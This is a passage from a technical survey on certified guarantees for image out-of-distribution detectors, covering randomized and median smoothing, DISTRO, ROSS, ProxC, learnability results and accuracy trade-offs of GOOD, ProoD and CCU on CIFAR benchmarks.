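The smoothing bound applies to the last probability. Suppose none of 10,000 noisy copies of the chimpanzee image gets a confidence above 0.2. Then, with 99.9% certainty, the chance of exceeding 0.2 under the noise is at most 0.0007 at x and at most 0.0035 anywhere within r = 0.06 of x. The certificate is 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.0035 = 0.203, compared with 0.327 from the average confidence. A network trained to give uniform output on outliers could well stay below 0.2 this consistently under small noise.

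### Taking the median

The averaging argument needs a score with known bounds, such as a probability. Many outlier detectors use unbounded scores, and a few extreme values can dominate their average. *Detection as Regression* (2020), a paper on certified object detection, uses the median of the noisy scores instead. Its certificate consists of two percentiles of the scores at x, one above the median and one below.

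To get the upper one, apply the smoothing bound to the event that the score is at most t. If this has probability u at x, it has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) − r/σ) at x′. The median at x′ is at most t once this is ½ or more, which happens when u is at least Φ(r/σ). So for every x′ within r of x,

median at x′ ≤ the Φ(r/σ) quantile of the scores at x

For r/σ = 0.5, this is the 69th percentile. If an outlier's noisy scores lie close together, their 69th percentile is close to their median and the certificate is tight.

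### Dirichlet-based models

A softmax classifier can give an even split between two classes both when it has seen many ambiguous examples and when it has seen nothing similar. Dirichlet-based models distinguish the two cases by outputting one positive number α_k per class, which works roughly like a count of the evidence for that class. The predicted probability is α_k divided by the sum over all classes. The pairs (1, 1) and (100, 100) both predict 50%, but the first rests on almost no evidence, which would mark the input as an outlier.

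In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested four such models with attacks and randomized smoothing. Their certificates apply to the label "in-distribution" or "outlier" and give no upper bound on confidence. If the model classifies a share p > 1/2 of an image's noisy copies as outliers, the majority label cannot change within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. These certificates suit a detector with a fixed threshold, but computing an AUC requires a new run for every threshold.

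The attack results concern other uses of the same uncertainty score. On CIFAR-10, the score separated correct from wrong predictions with an area under the precision-recall curve of 92.9% to 98.7% across four models. Attacks on the predicted class with a Euclidean radius of 0.5 reduced this to between 7.8% and 37.6%. PriorNet, the best of the four under attack, was also the only one trained on outliers. In the ICML 2021 version of *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, median smoothing made the models significantly more robust, while adversarial training, already included in the 2020 version, had only a minor effect.

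### ROSS is tested by attack only

ROSS, a detector that Stoica and colleagues presented in May 2026, also takes the median score over noisy copies, 25 in this case, but they state no certificate for it. ROSS compares the median with a level S₉₅ that 95% of held-out in-distribution images exceed. If the median is below S₉₅, it is the final score. If it is above, ROSS multiplies the excess by 1 + 0.05/m, where m is the median distance of the 25 scores from their median, so the excess is increased more when the scores vary less.

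A certificate would be possible in principle. If the upper percentile for an outlier lies below S₉₅, no perturbation within r can trigger the bonus, so the bound on the median is also a bound on the ROSS score. With the default noise of 0.1 and r = 0.05, the largest of 25 scores has about a 99.99% chance of exceeding the required 69th percentile. But the smallest attack in the paper changes each pixel value by up to 2/255, which corresponds to r = 0.43. The required percentile is about 99.9993, and estimating it would take around a million noisy copies. At 8/255, the largest attack, r is more than 17 times the noise, and no practical number of copies would be enough.

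The noise level sets a trade-off between normal and attacked images. For CIFAR-10, with a base score called GEN that measures the entropy of the softmax output, the AUCs averaged over six sets of outliers were, in percent:

| Noise σ | No attack | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 77.7 | 55.7 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 79.3 | 66.7 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 (default) | 84.7 | 78.8 | 71.6 | 54.3 |
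| 0.25 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 57.2 | 50.5 |

Without smoothing, the AUC at 8/255 was 3.5%. Smoothing raised it to 54.3%, which is a large gain but still close to chance. If the threshold keeps 95% of the in-distribution images, 88% of the attacked outliers also pass. On CIFAR-100, the AUC of plain confidence rose from 5.7% to 37.5%, which is still worse than chance.

Besides these attacks on the base score, Stoica and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that averages gradients over noisy copies. At a radius of 4/255, it left the AUC about three points higher than the ordinary attack did. They explain that averaged gradients are noisy estimates and bring no advantage at this noise level. The adaptive attack may instead have been badly tuned, since an attack designed for the full detector should do at least as well as the ordinary one. Gradient-free attacks did not reliably work within 8/255 either.

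ROSS adds little running time. The 25 copies go through the network as one batch, which took 11.4 milliseconds per image instead of 9.6 on a consumer graphics card. Five copies worked nearly as well.

### What DISTRO certifies

DISTRO, which adds a diffusion denoiser to ProoD, has a second set of guarantees besides the interval bounds on ProoD's detector. Franco and colleagues smooth the whole model and prove that, if its confidence at x is p > ½, then for every x′ closer than σΦ⁻¹(p),

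Conf(x′) ≤ p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p)

The proof bounds the slope of the smoothed probabilities. The slope in any direction is the average of the score times the noise in that direction, divided by σ². Because the score is between 0 and 1, the slope is at most √(2/π)/σ. Multiplying this bound by the distance gives the second term.

The theorem is correct but poorly suited to outliers. It covers only images on which the smoothed model's confidence p is above 50%, and a good model should be far less confident than that on an outlier such as a chimpanzee. The restriction comes from the radius σΦ⁻¹(p), which is used to certify class labels and is zero or negative when p ≤ ½. Contrary to what the paper suggests, the slope limit holds for every p, and so does the sharper bound Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). The theorem's bound exceeds 100% when p is above about 0.66.

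The scoring is a bigger problem. Franco and colleagues gave every image with p ≤ ½ a score of 0 and used the bound as the score for all others, both in-distribution images and outliers. Because the bound rises with p, this ranks images in the same order as their unattacked smoothed confidence, except that all images with p ≤ ½ tie at 0. The resulting "guaranteed" Euclidean AUC is therefore not a lower bound on the worst case. For example, an outlier with p = 0.45 scores 0, below an in-distribution image with p = 0.55, but with σ = 0.12, an attack within a distance of 0.06 may raise the outlier's p to as much as 0.65.

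On CIFAR-10, averaged over several sets of outliers, these figures were 89.0% for DISTRO, 52.4% for ProoD, 46.9% for Outlier Exposure and 97.2% for ATOM. They measure how well the smoothed models separate CIFAR-10 images from outliers without any attack. ATOM's figure should be read with caution, since its AUC under l∞ attacks of radius 0.01 was 44.7%. In the comparison with retrained models, the paper lists an l∞ guarantee of 97.6% for ATOM next to an adversarial AUC of 62.8%. The guarantee is a lower bound on the worst-case AUC and the adversarial AUC is an upper bound, so at least one of the two is wrong.

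Franco and colleagues warn that their Euclidean and l∞ figures are not directly comparable, and suggest counting only radii of at least √3072 · 0.01 = 0.554. Their own settings cannot certify a radius that large. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies agree, a failure probability of 0.001 allows at most p = 0.9993, which gives a radius of 0.38.

The denoiser does help with in-distribution images, which ProoD does not try to protect. On CIFAR-10 test images with σ = 0.12, smoothing certified the correct label at some radius above zero for 82.8% of images with DISTRO and 33.9% with ProoD. With σ = 0.25, the shares were 65.6% and 13.5%. Both models had a clean accuracy of 95.5%, but under l∞ attacks of radius 2/255, accuracy was 73.3% for DISTRO and 2.7% for ProoD. Each label certificate holds with probability 99.9%, while the accuracy under attack is measured and not certified. Computing each certificate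 requires running 10,000 noisy copies of the image through the denoiser and the classifier.

### Scores that cannot change quickly

A limit on the slope is enough for a certificate, whether it comes from smoothing or from the network's construction. A score s is 1-Lipschitz if it never changes by more than the distance between two inputs:

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖₂

One evaluation at x then gives a certificate at every radius, since s(x′) ≤ s(x) + r within distance r. The computation uses no noise or sampling, and the certificate has no failure probability. A network satisfies this bound if no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. A ReLU never does, and a linear layer doesn't if the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, is at most 1. In 2023, Béthune and colleagues used such networks for one-class detectors,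 which learn from a single kind of data and score how well an input fits it.

The scale of the score limits how useful the certificate is. For an l∞ radius of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, an outlier must score at least 0.554 below the in-distribution images, so the network has to separate the two groups by more than that without exceeding the limit on its slope. Multiplying the score by ten doesn't help, because that also multiplies the slope by ten.

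The exact smoothing bound is generally tighter than the bound from the slope limit alone. The largest slope of a smoothed probability is 0.4/σ, half the value in the DISTRO proof, because the worst-case score counts only the noise that points one way. For the chimpanzee at 15%, with σ = 0.12 and r = 0.06, the slope limit gives a bound of 0.35, while the exact bound is 0.296.

A 1-Lipschitz score can stay high far from the data, since a constant score is 1-Lipschitz. But the negative distance from x to a fixed region around the training data is also 1-Lipschitz, by the triangle inequality, and it decreases without limit as x moves away from the region. A detector with exactly this score would have both ball certificates and a distance bound, but a trained network only approximates the score.

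### Certificates that are valid on average

The main practical obstacle to smoothing is that it runs the model on thousands of noisy copies of each input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) introduces ProxC, which replaces the certificate with a test that needs only one pass. The test is calibrated so that the probability of an attacker changing an input's predicted class and the test still approving the input stays below a chosen α. This guarantee holds on average over future inputs, for any perturbation within the radius, provided the clean inputs are exchangeable with a calibration set.

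On ImageNet, with a Euclidean radius of 0.14, σ = 0.5 and α = 5%, smoothing certified 70.1% of the images with 2,000 passes per image. ProxC approved 56.1% with 51 passes per image, 50 of them to choose the label, and its measured error rate was 2.3%. When ProxC was used as a first filter and the full certificate was run on every image it rejected, the two together approved 72.4% with an average of 829 passes per image.

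These guarantees cover class labels, so applying them to outliers requires a different kind of error. The general theorem of Zargarbashi and colleagues allows this. Let the error be that an outlier's confidence exceeds a threshold t, which happens less often as t rises and never at t = 1. Take n calibration outliers, add noise once to each, and choose the smallest t for which

(1 + number of outliers with confidence above t) / (n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ)

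A future outlier that receives the worst perturbation within radius r, and then fresh noise, would pass the threshold with probability at most α. For α = 5% and r/σ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1.6%, so at most 14 of 999 calibration outliers may pass. For an l∞ radius of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 would require at least about 340 calibration outliers, and σ = 0.12 would require several billion.

Each new input would need one pass, compared with 10,000 for DISTRO, but the guarantee would no longer certify any individual image as safe. It would bound a rate, as the missed-outlier guarantee of Liu and colleagues does, while allowing an attacker to perturb every outlier. Losing per-image guarantees matters more when a user needs an answer about a particular image than when the aim is only to report a detection rate, since the guaranteed AUC is also an average over outliers.

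The calibration set must be exchangeable with future inputs, which is harder to ensure for outliers than for in-distribution images. In-distribution images come from a known source, so a held-out sample meets this assumption, but outliers can be anything outside the classes. A threshold calibrated on OpenImages photographs would be valid for further photographs from OpenImages but could fail on smooth noise or house numbers. A ball certificate holds for its outlier whatever the source.

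## How far the guarantees reach

A ball certificate holds for its outlier whatever collection the outlier comes from, but it covers only the images right next to that outlier. CIFAR images are points in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value, and sides of length 1. An l∞ ball of radius 0.01 is a smaller cube with sides of at most 0.02. It therefore fills at most

0.02^3072 ≈ 10^−5219

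of the space of valid images. Even if GOOD had a perfect certificate for each of its 50 million training outliers, the balls together would fill less than 10^−5211 of it.

The far-field guarantees cover an infinite region, but much of it may lie outside the cube of valid images. ProoD's ray limit does not bound the confidence on any particular image. CCU's density formula, however, certified a confidence of at most 1.1/K on all 200 of Meinke and Hein's uniform-noise images, which are random points of the cube. If CCU's certified region filled less than 98.5% of the cube, the chance of all 200 landing in it would be below 5%.

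Volume is a poor measure of usefulness, however, because nearly all of the cube is noise that no camera would produce. CCU covers most of the cube, but its l∞ bounds are all vacuous. Volume is also misleading for l∞ balls. A ball of radius 0.49 around a uniformly grey image fills only 10^−27 of the cube, yet it contains every image whose pixel values all lie between 0.01 and 0.99.

The guarantee covers only changes that keep an outlier inside its l∞ ball. Brightening the chimpanzee photograph by 0.02 everywhere takes it out of its ball, and shifting it sideways by one pixel almost certainly does too, though both images still show the same chimpanzee. Meinke and colleagues list the restriction to l∞ changes as a limitation, and they expect that other kinds of change would need a different bounding method from IBP.

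### What an accepted image rules out

Suppose a system accepts an image only if the classifier's confidence is above a threshold t. If an outlier z has a certificate of at most t, the system rejects every valid image within ε of z. For example, GOOD's certificate for the chimpanzee photograph is 22.7% at ε = 0.01, so a system with a 60% threshold rejects every valid image within 0.01 of that photograph.

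A much simpler system can protect against a fixed list of outliers equally well by storing the list and rejecting every image within ε of an entry. It works with any classifier and needs no special training. Certified training is worth using only for outliers that nobody has stored. For example, some chimpanzee photographs not yet taken will have certificates below the threshold, so the protection will cover them too.

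An outlier that nobody has checked may well have a certificate above the threshold, and its confidence may be above the threshold even without an attack. For GOOD₈₀ on CIFAR-10, Bitterwolf and colleagues report an average certificate of 64.4% on CIFAR-100 photographs and 51.8% on classroom photographs, compared with an average confidence of 64.1% on CIFAR-10's own test photographs.

Certificates for a random sample of outliers support a statistical claim about other outliers from the same source. ProoD has a guaranteed AUC of 46.1% on a sample of 1,000 CIFAR-100 photographs. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.9 points, so for a fixed set of in-distribution images, the guaranteed AUC for the whole source is at least 42.2% with 95% confidence. This bound does not apply to other sources.

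Computing a certificate for an incoming image does not help either. The certificate is an upper bound on the model's confidence on that image, so it is above t for every accepted image, whether the image shows a dog or a tampered chimpanzee.

### Radii larger than the training radius

IBP can compute a certificate at any radius, using wider starting intervals for larger radii. GOOD and ProoD both keep much of their guaranteed AUC at radii they were not trained for, although no theorem ensures this.

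| Model | Radius in training | Larger radius | Outliers | Guaranteed AUC, training radius | Guaranteed AUC, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD₁₀₀, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.4 | FashionMNIST | 78.0 | 48.8 |
| GOOD₁₀₀, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.4 | CIFAR-10 in grey | 99.4 | 75.9 |
| GOOD₁₀₀, SVHN | 0.03 | 0.06 | CIFAR-100 | 97.3 | 80.6 |
| GOOD₈₀, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.03 | CIFAR-100 | 42.3 | 32.6 |
| GOOD₈₀, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.03 | Classroom photographs | 55.2 | 41.0 |
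| ProoD, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 8/255 | CIFAR-100 | 46.1 | 39.2 |
| ProoD, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 8/255 | Classroom photographs | 58.3 | 50.2 |
| ProoD, CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 17.3 | 13.7 |
| ProoD, Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 8/255 | Flowers | 57.5 | 42.8 |
| ProoD, Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 8/255 | Smooth noise | 52.7 | 31.6 |

ProoD's larger radius, about 0.031, is the usual one in research on adversarial attacks. At that radius its bounds remain fairly tight, within five points of the adversarial AUC on every set of outliers that Meinke and colleagues tested.

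ACET, which trains on attacks, lost more robustness at a larger radius than GOOD₈₀, which trains on certified bounds. At a radius of 0.01, ACET had an adversarial AUC of 74.5% on CIFAR-100 photographs and GOOD₈₀ had 48.2%. When Bitterwolf and colleagues tripled the radius, ACET fell to 34.5% and GOOD₈₀ to 36.0%.

Guaranteeing low confidence over too large a radius would make the classifier useless. At a radius of 0.5, the ball around a uniformly grey image contains every possible image, including all the digits, so guaranteeing low confidence throughout that ball would force low confidence on everything.

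### False positive rates at a fixed threshold

A deployed detector needs a threshold, and researchers often choose the one that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. The false positive rate is then the share of outliers that the detector accepts. A detector that scored images at random would have a rate of 95%. The certificates give an upper bound on the worst-case rate, and attacks give a lower bound. The rates below are in percent, at a radius of 0.01.

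| Model | Outliers | No attack | Under attack | Certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProoD, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 48.0 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| ProoD, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 9.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ProoD, Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 18.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GOOD₈₀, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 65.1 | 84.8 | 100.0 |
| GOOD₈₀, CIFAR-10 | Classroom photographs | 6.0 | 24.7 | 100.0 |
| ProoD's detector alone, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 83.9 | 87.2 | 87.5 |
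| ProoD's detector alone, Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 59.2 | 65.0 | 65.2 |

The attack pushed almost every outlier above the threshold, so loose bounds do not explain ProoD's failure here. The bias shift explains much of it. Suppose the threshold is 50%. With ten classes, ProoD can certify that an outlier's confidence stays below the threshold only if the detector's upper bound is at most (0.5 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.44. With Δ = 3, the detector's bound before the shift must then be below 4%, which is hard to achieve for any outlier that resembles a CIFAR-10 photograph.

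Meinke and colleagues conclude that non-trivial bounds on the worst-case rate are "beyond all current methods". This is true of the complete classifiers they tested, but their own detector, used alone, has a certified rate of 65.2% on flowers.

GOOD's earlier results on SVHN also imply useful bounds, although neither paper reports them. For an outlier z, let S(z) be the share of in-distribution images with confidence above z's certificate. The average of S(z) over the outliers is the guaranteed AUC, G. The detector provably rejects z whenever S(z) is above 0.95. If this holds for a share f of the outliers, then G ≤ f + 0.95 · (1 − f), and so

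f ≥ (G − 0.95)/0.05

GOOD₁₀₀ has G = 97.3% on CIFAR-100 photographs at a radius of 0.03, so f is at least 46% and the worst-case false positive rate is at most 54%. On classroom photographs, where G is 98.9%, the rate is at most 22%. House numbers are much easier to tell apart from photographs than animals and vehicles are. The formula gives no guarantee when G is below 95%, which is the case for every ProoD result on photographs.

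### The choice of training outliers

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew the dataset because of concerns about offensive class labels, so Meinke and colleagues trained their main CIFAR models on OpenImages instead. The change made it harder to detect even unperturbed outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the training task and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the AUC of Outlier Exposure fell from 96.1% to 91.1%. With the two datasets swapped, it fell from 83.9% to 77.4%, which is no better than the 77.7% of a network trained without any outliers.

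Both CIFAR datasets are subsets of Tiny Images, so the training outliers come from the same collection as the test outliers even after the CIFAR pictures are removed. A good result on CIFAR-100 after training on Tiny Images is therefore weaker evidence about unfamiliar outliers than it seems.

The way researchers shrink photographs may matter too. After training on OpenImages, Outlier Exposure had an AUC of at least 99.7% on held-out OpenImages photographs and on photographs of classrooms and places, all shrunk from larger pictures. The AUC was 93.6% on Tiny Images and 91.1% on CIFAR-100. The network may partly recognise traces of the resizing rather than the content. Nobody appears to have tested this for these models, and an attack could easily disrupt such traces.

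ProoD's guaranteed AUC can be higher on other outliers than on the kind it trained on. For CIFAR-10, ProoD trained only on outliers from OpenImages, and its guaranteed AUC was 47.7% on held-out OpenImages photographs, 58.7% on photographs of places and 57.6% on textures.

Another problem is that some training outliers show in-distribution classes, which is why GOOD₈₀ certifies only 80% of its outliers. When Bitterwolf and colleagues raised that share to 95%, the average certificate on CIFAR-100 photographs fell from 64.4% to 52.0%, but the average confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs fell almost as much, from 64.1% to 53.1%. Restricted ImageNet avoids most of this conflict because its labels separate the nine groups of animals from everything else. In an application without such labels, someone would have to decide which pictures belong to none of the classes.

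### Only the outliers are protected

GOOD and ProoD certify nothing about in-distribution inputs, such as a dog photograph given to a classifier trained on cats and dogs. An attacker could change the photograph slightly so that the system rejects it, or so that the classifier confidently calls it a cat. Attacks by Franco and colleagues reduced ProoD's accuracy to only 2.7%.

Meinke and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. They argue that an invisible change should never turn an outlier into an in-distribution image, whereas a changed dog photograph may reasonably count as out-of-distribution if the change is unlike ordinary camera noise. They also argue that robust methods reduce accuracy, which discourages people from using them.

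The second argument is stronger than the first. At a radius of 0.01, a person sees the same dog before and after the attack, and the same chimpanzee. The asymmetry makes more sense in terms of consequences. If a car wrongly rejects an image, it can hand control to the driver, but if it wrongly accepts one, it carries on. There is no such fallback when a dog is confidently misclassified, and outlier detectors aren't designed to catch that error.

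Combining ProoD's detector with a robust classifier addresses part of this. The robust ResNet-18 that Meinke and colleagues used had 87.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.99% for the ordinary ProoD model, and 58.5% accuracy under attacks of radius 8/255. Adding the detector leaves both of the robust classifier's accuracies unchanged.

However, the 58.5% measures correct labels, not accepted images. The detector isn't trained to be robust around in-distribution images, so an attacker may be able to lower its output on a dog photograph until the combined confidence is close to 10%. The label would still be "dog", but a system with a confidence threshold would reject the image.

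False-alarm guarantees, by contrast, protect in-distribution inputs and not outliers. Balachandran tested his adaptive detector, WARDEN, by moving each outlier part of the way towards its nearest in-distribution neighbour in the detector's feature space. The false-alarm rate stayed low, as his theorem requires, falling from 5.8% to 4.5%. But the share of outliers that WARDEN caught fell from 61.5% before they were moved to 21.6% when they were moved a quarter of the way and 0.4% when they were moved three quarters of the way.

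### Limits on learning to detect outliers

Separate theoretical work concerns when any algorithm can learn to recognise outliers from in-distribution samples alone. Fang and colleagues began this work in 2022. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) give a necessary condition for learning and prove that learning is impossible in several settings. They note that some of the conditions behind these impossibility results may not hold in practice.

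Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish uniform from non-uniform learning. In uniform learning, one sample size achieves a given error for every allowed pair of in-distribution and outlier distribution, while in non-uniform learning the required sample size may depend on the pair. If the two distributions overlap, no rule can avoid all errors. They prove that non-uniform learning can be impossible even when the distributions do not overlap at all, which disproves a conjecture from the 2022 work.

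A one-dimensional example shows why. In one world, in-distribution inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and outliers lie elsewhere. In another, in-distribution inputs take only a billion particular values between −1 and 1, and the outliers lie in the gaps. A thousand samples look the same in both worlds. A learner that accepts the whole interval accepts every outlier in the second world, while one that accepts only the values it has seen rejects nearly every in-distribution input in the first.

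Stronger assumptions make learning possible:

| Assumption | Sample size may depend on the case | One sample size for all cases |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap wider than a fixed distance τ | Possible | Possible if the in-distribution region has bounded size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities changes gradually | Possible | Possible if the in-distribution region has bounded size |
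| No overlap, and a convex in-distribution region | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the in-distribution has a density | Possible | Impossible, even with bounded size |

With a gap of τ, the learner accepts every input within τ of a training sample. No outlier lies that close, so it never accepts one, and with enough samples it accepts nearly all in-distribution inputs. The number of samples needed can be enormous. If τ is 0.01 in l∞ distance and in-distribution images fill half the CIFAR cube evenly, the learner needs more than 10^5218, because the ball of radius τ around each sample covers so little of the cube. Real photographs are far less spread out. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties.

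Detectors that rely on a single score, such as confidence, can also fail to separate in-distribution inputs from others. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) restates a 2021 result that, unless almost every score corresponds to only one input, some other distribution of inputs has exactly the same distribution of scores as the in-distribution inputs. A detector that flags 5% of in-distribution inputs then also flags 5% of inputs from that other distribution. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, these could be outliers whose confidences have the same distribution as those of the real images of dogs and trucks.

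Ball certificates start from an image that somebody has already identified as an outlier, so they neither contradict any of this nor solve the learning problem. GOOD and ProoD train on outliers, which the theory of Garov and Chaudhuri does not allow, but the outliers they encounter in use may come from a different distribution.

### What a safety case needs

Before a car or a medical device goes into service, its developers may need a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that it is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review how outlier detection could contribute to a safety case. Engineers derive requirements for each component from the hazards it could cause. Before deployment, independent testers verify the model on data not used in training, with formal tests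 where possible.

A ball certificate fits the call for formal tests well. Anyone with the network's weights can recompute it, and the result doesn't depend on the tester's skill at designing attacks. But the safety case would also have to justify the radius, the threshold and the list of outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose training settings that kept training stable and allowed guarantees over meaningful radii, but they do not derive the radius of 0.01 from a hazard in any application. Hodge and colleagues list blurred camera images, vibrating sensor mountings and more rain or fog than the designers expected among the causes of trouble. These can change pixel values by far more than 0.01, so a certificate for a clear image would not cover such changes.

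All safety claims apply only within the operational design domain, the conditions the developers designed the system for. For a traffic-sign detector built for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside this domain, and low confidence is the right response. A rare European sign lies inside the domain even though it hardly appears in the training data. Low confidence on that sign might prevent a confident mistake, but the system would still have failed to recognise a sign it was built to recognise.

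Hodge and colleagues also require monitoring throughout the system's life, because operating conditions change and can invalidate the original evidence. The certificates would remain valid as long as the network did not change, but the tested outliers might no longer resemble the ones the system received. Developers would have to collect new outliers during operation and compute certificates for those too.

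## What the guarantees cost in accuracy, detection and computation

A developer who wants certificates for a safety case also has to accept their effect on the classifier's performance on ordinary inputs. Whether the published claims of little or no loss hold depends on the baseline. Meinke and Hein write that CCU loses neither accuracy nor detection performance, Bitterwolf and colleagues report almost no loss in accuracy for GOOD, and Meinke and colleagues describe ProoD's guarantees as coming "(almost) for free".

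The natural baseline for accuracy is a plain network trained only on in-distribution images. The baseline for detection is Outlier Exposure (OE), because all three methods train on outliers and should therefore detect unperturbed outliers better than a plain network. The baseline's architecture also matters, because if a method works only with a weak architecture, a developer who gives up the guarantee can switch to a stronger one.

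The table shows both baselines for CIFAR-10, with all figures in percent. The clean AUCs are for unperturbed CIFAR-100 photographs, and the guaranteed AUCs are for the same photographs at an l∞ radius of 0.01.

| Method, training outliers | Accuracy: plain | Accuracy: OE | Accuracy: method | Clean AUC: plain | Clean AUC: OE | Clean AUC: method | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCU, Tiny Images | 94.4 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 87.3 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 0.0 |
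| GOOD₈₀, Tiny Images | 90.1 | 90.7 | 90.1 | 84.3 | 92.4 | 85.6 | 42.3 |
| GOOD₈₀, OpenImages | 95.0 | 94.9 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 91.1 | 76.7 | 47.1 |
| ProoD, OpenImages | 95.0 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 91.1 | 89.8 | 46.1 |
| ACET, OpenImages | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.4 | 90.0 | 91.1 | 86.0 | 0.0 |
| ATOM, OpenImages | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.6 | 90.0 | 91.1 | 78.3 | 0.0 |

The plain and OE networks in the second row have the same shallow design as GOOD. In all other rows they are ResNet-18s, which have 18 layers and shortcut connections between them. CCU's guaranteed AUC is for the version that Bitterwolf and colleagues retrained.

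### CCU on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The claim that CCU loses no accuracy is fair for CIFAR-10, MNIST, FashionMNIST and SVHN. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, CCU made 580 errors, 20 more than the plain network and 110 more than OE. On the other three datasets, its error rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the plain network's. When Bitterwolf and colleagues retrained CCU for CIFAR-10 with their own shallow design, it was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the plain network.

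CCU was less accurate than the other two methods on CIFAR-100, with an error rate of 25.9%, compared with 23.3% for the plain network and 24.7% for OE. A sample of 10,000 images gives a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain the 2.6-point gap between CCU and the plain network. The paper gives only one figure per method, so differences between training runs might explain part of the gap. OE alone accounts for 1.4 of the 2.6 points. Its training outliers probably include many objects from the hundred classes, and the loss pushes the network towards uniform output on those objects.

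On CIFAR-10, CCU's clean AUC averaged 96.8% over six sets of outliers, compared with 97.3% for OE and 92.6% for the plain network. On CIFAR-100, CCU was about one point ahead of OE, but only because it did better on noise. Its AUC on smooth noise was 94.6%, compared with 86.9% for OE. CCU was slightly worse at detecting photographs that resemble the CIFAR-100 classes, with an AUC of 80.2% against OE's 81.6% on CIFAR-10 images and 81.4% against 83.8% on a subset of ImageNet.

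CCU's confidence is below 11% on 529 CIFAR-10 test images. These are more than 5% of the test set, so a system that accepts 95% of the test images must use a confidence threshold below 11%. A certified upper bound of 11% on confidence in a ball around a noise image then does not prove that the system would reject everything in the ball. The certificates would suffice with a threshold of exactly 11%, but the system would reject all 529 test images. This problem does not arise on CIFAR-100 at a 95% acceptance rate, because far fewer test images fall below the certified level.

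### GOOD and its own plain network

Bitterwolf and colleagues gave their baselines the same architecture as GOOD, which for SVHN and CIFAR-10 has five convolutional and three fully connected layers, with no normalization. This isolates the effect of training with interval bounds, which is small. On CIFAR-10, GOOD₈₀ and the plain network both reached 90.1%. On SVHN, GOOD₁₀₀ reached 96.3% and the plain network 95.5%. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 98.7%, more than doubling the errors on 10,000 digits from 60 to 130.

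The comparison leaves out the accuracy lost to the architecture itself. GOOD needs a shallow network because interval bounds become loose in deep ones, whereas a plain classifier can be deep. On CIFAR-10, the plain ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 94.4% in the experiments of Meinke and Hein and 95.0% in those of Meinke and colleagues. The shallow network makes roughly twice as many errors, even before certified training. The difference is much smaller on SVHN, where the plain ResNet-18 reached 97.1%.

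When Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD with OpenImages as the training outliers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.4% for GOOD₈₀ and 87.0% for GOOD₁₀₀. A plain network trains without outliers, so the earlier 90.1% is still a reasonable baseline for the shallow design. GOOD is about three points below that baseline and about eight below the ResNet-18. The change of outliers is the most likely reason these results differ from the earlier ones, though other differences between the two sets of experiments could also contribute.

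GOOD failed on CIFAR-100. Meinke and colleagues trained it with the code, hyperparameters and schedule that had worked for CIFAR-10, and no model reached 25% accuracy, while the plain ResNet-18 reached 77.4%. More tuning might have helped, but the problem is also harder, because GOOD's loss depends on the largest logit difference, and there are 10,000 differences with 100 classes, compared with 100 for CIFAR-10.

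### GOOD's trade-off on CIFAR-10

Certifying a larger share of the training outliers barely changed GOOD's clean AUC on MNIST and SVHN but sharply lowered it on CIFAR-10. The figures below are percentages, with CIFAR-100 photographs as the outliers.

| Model | Accuracy | Clean AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.1 | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| OE | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
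| ACET | 89.3 | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| GOOD₀ | 89.8 | 92.9 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| GOOD₂₀ | 88.5 | 90.3 | 32.4 | 11.8 |
| GOOD₄₀ | 89.5 | 89.6 | 38.2 | 24.8 |
| GOOD₆₀ | 90.2 | 88.6 | 42.6 | 34.9 |
| GOOD₈₀ | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD₉₀ | 90.2 | 81.7 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| GOOD₉₅ | 90.4 | 80.3 | 52.0 | 50.8 |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

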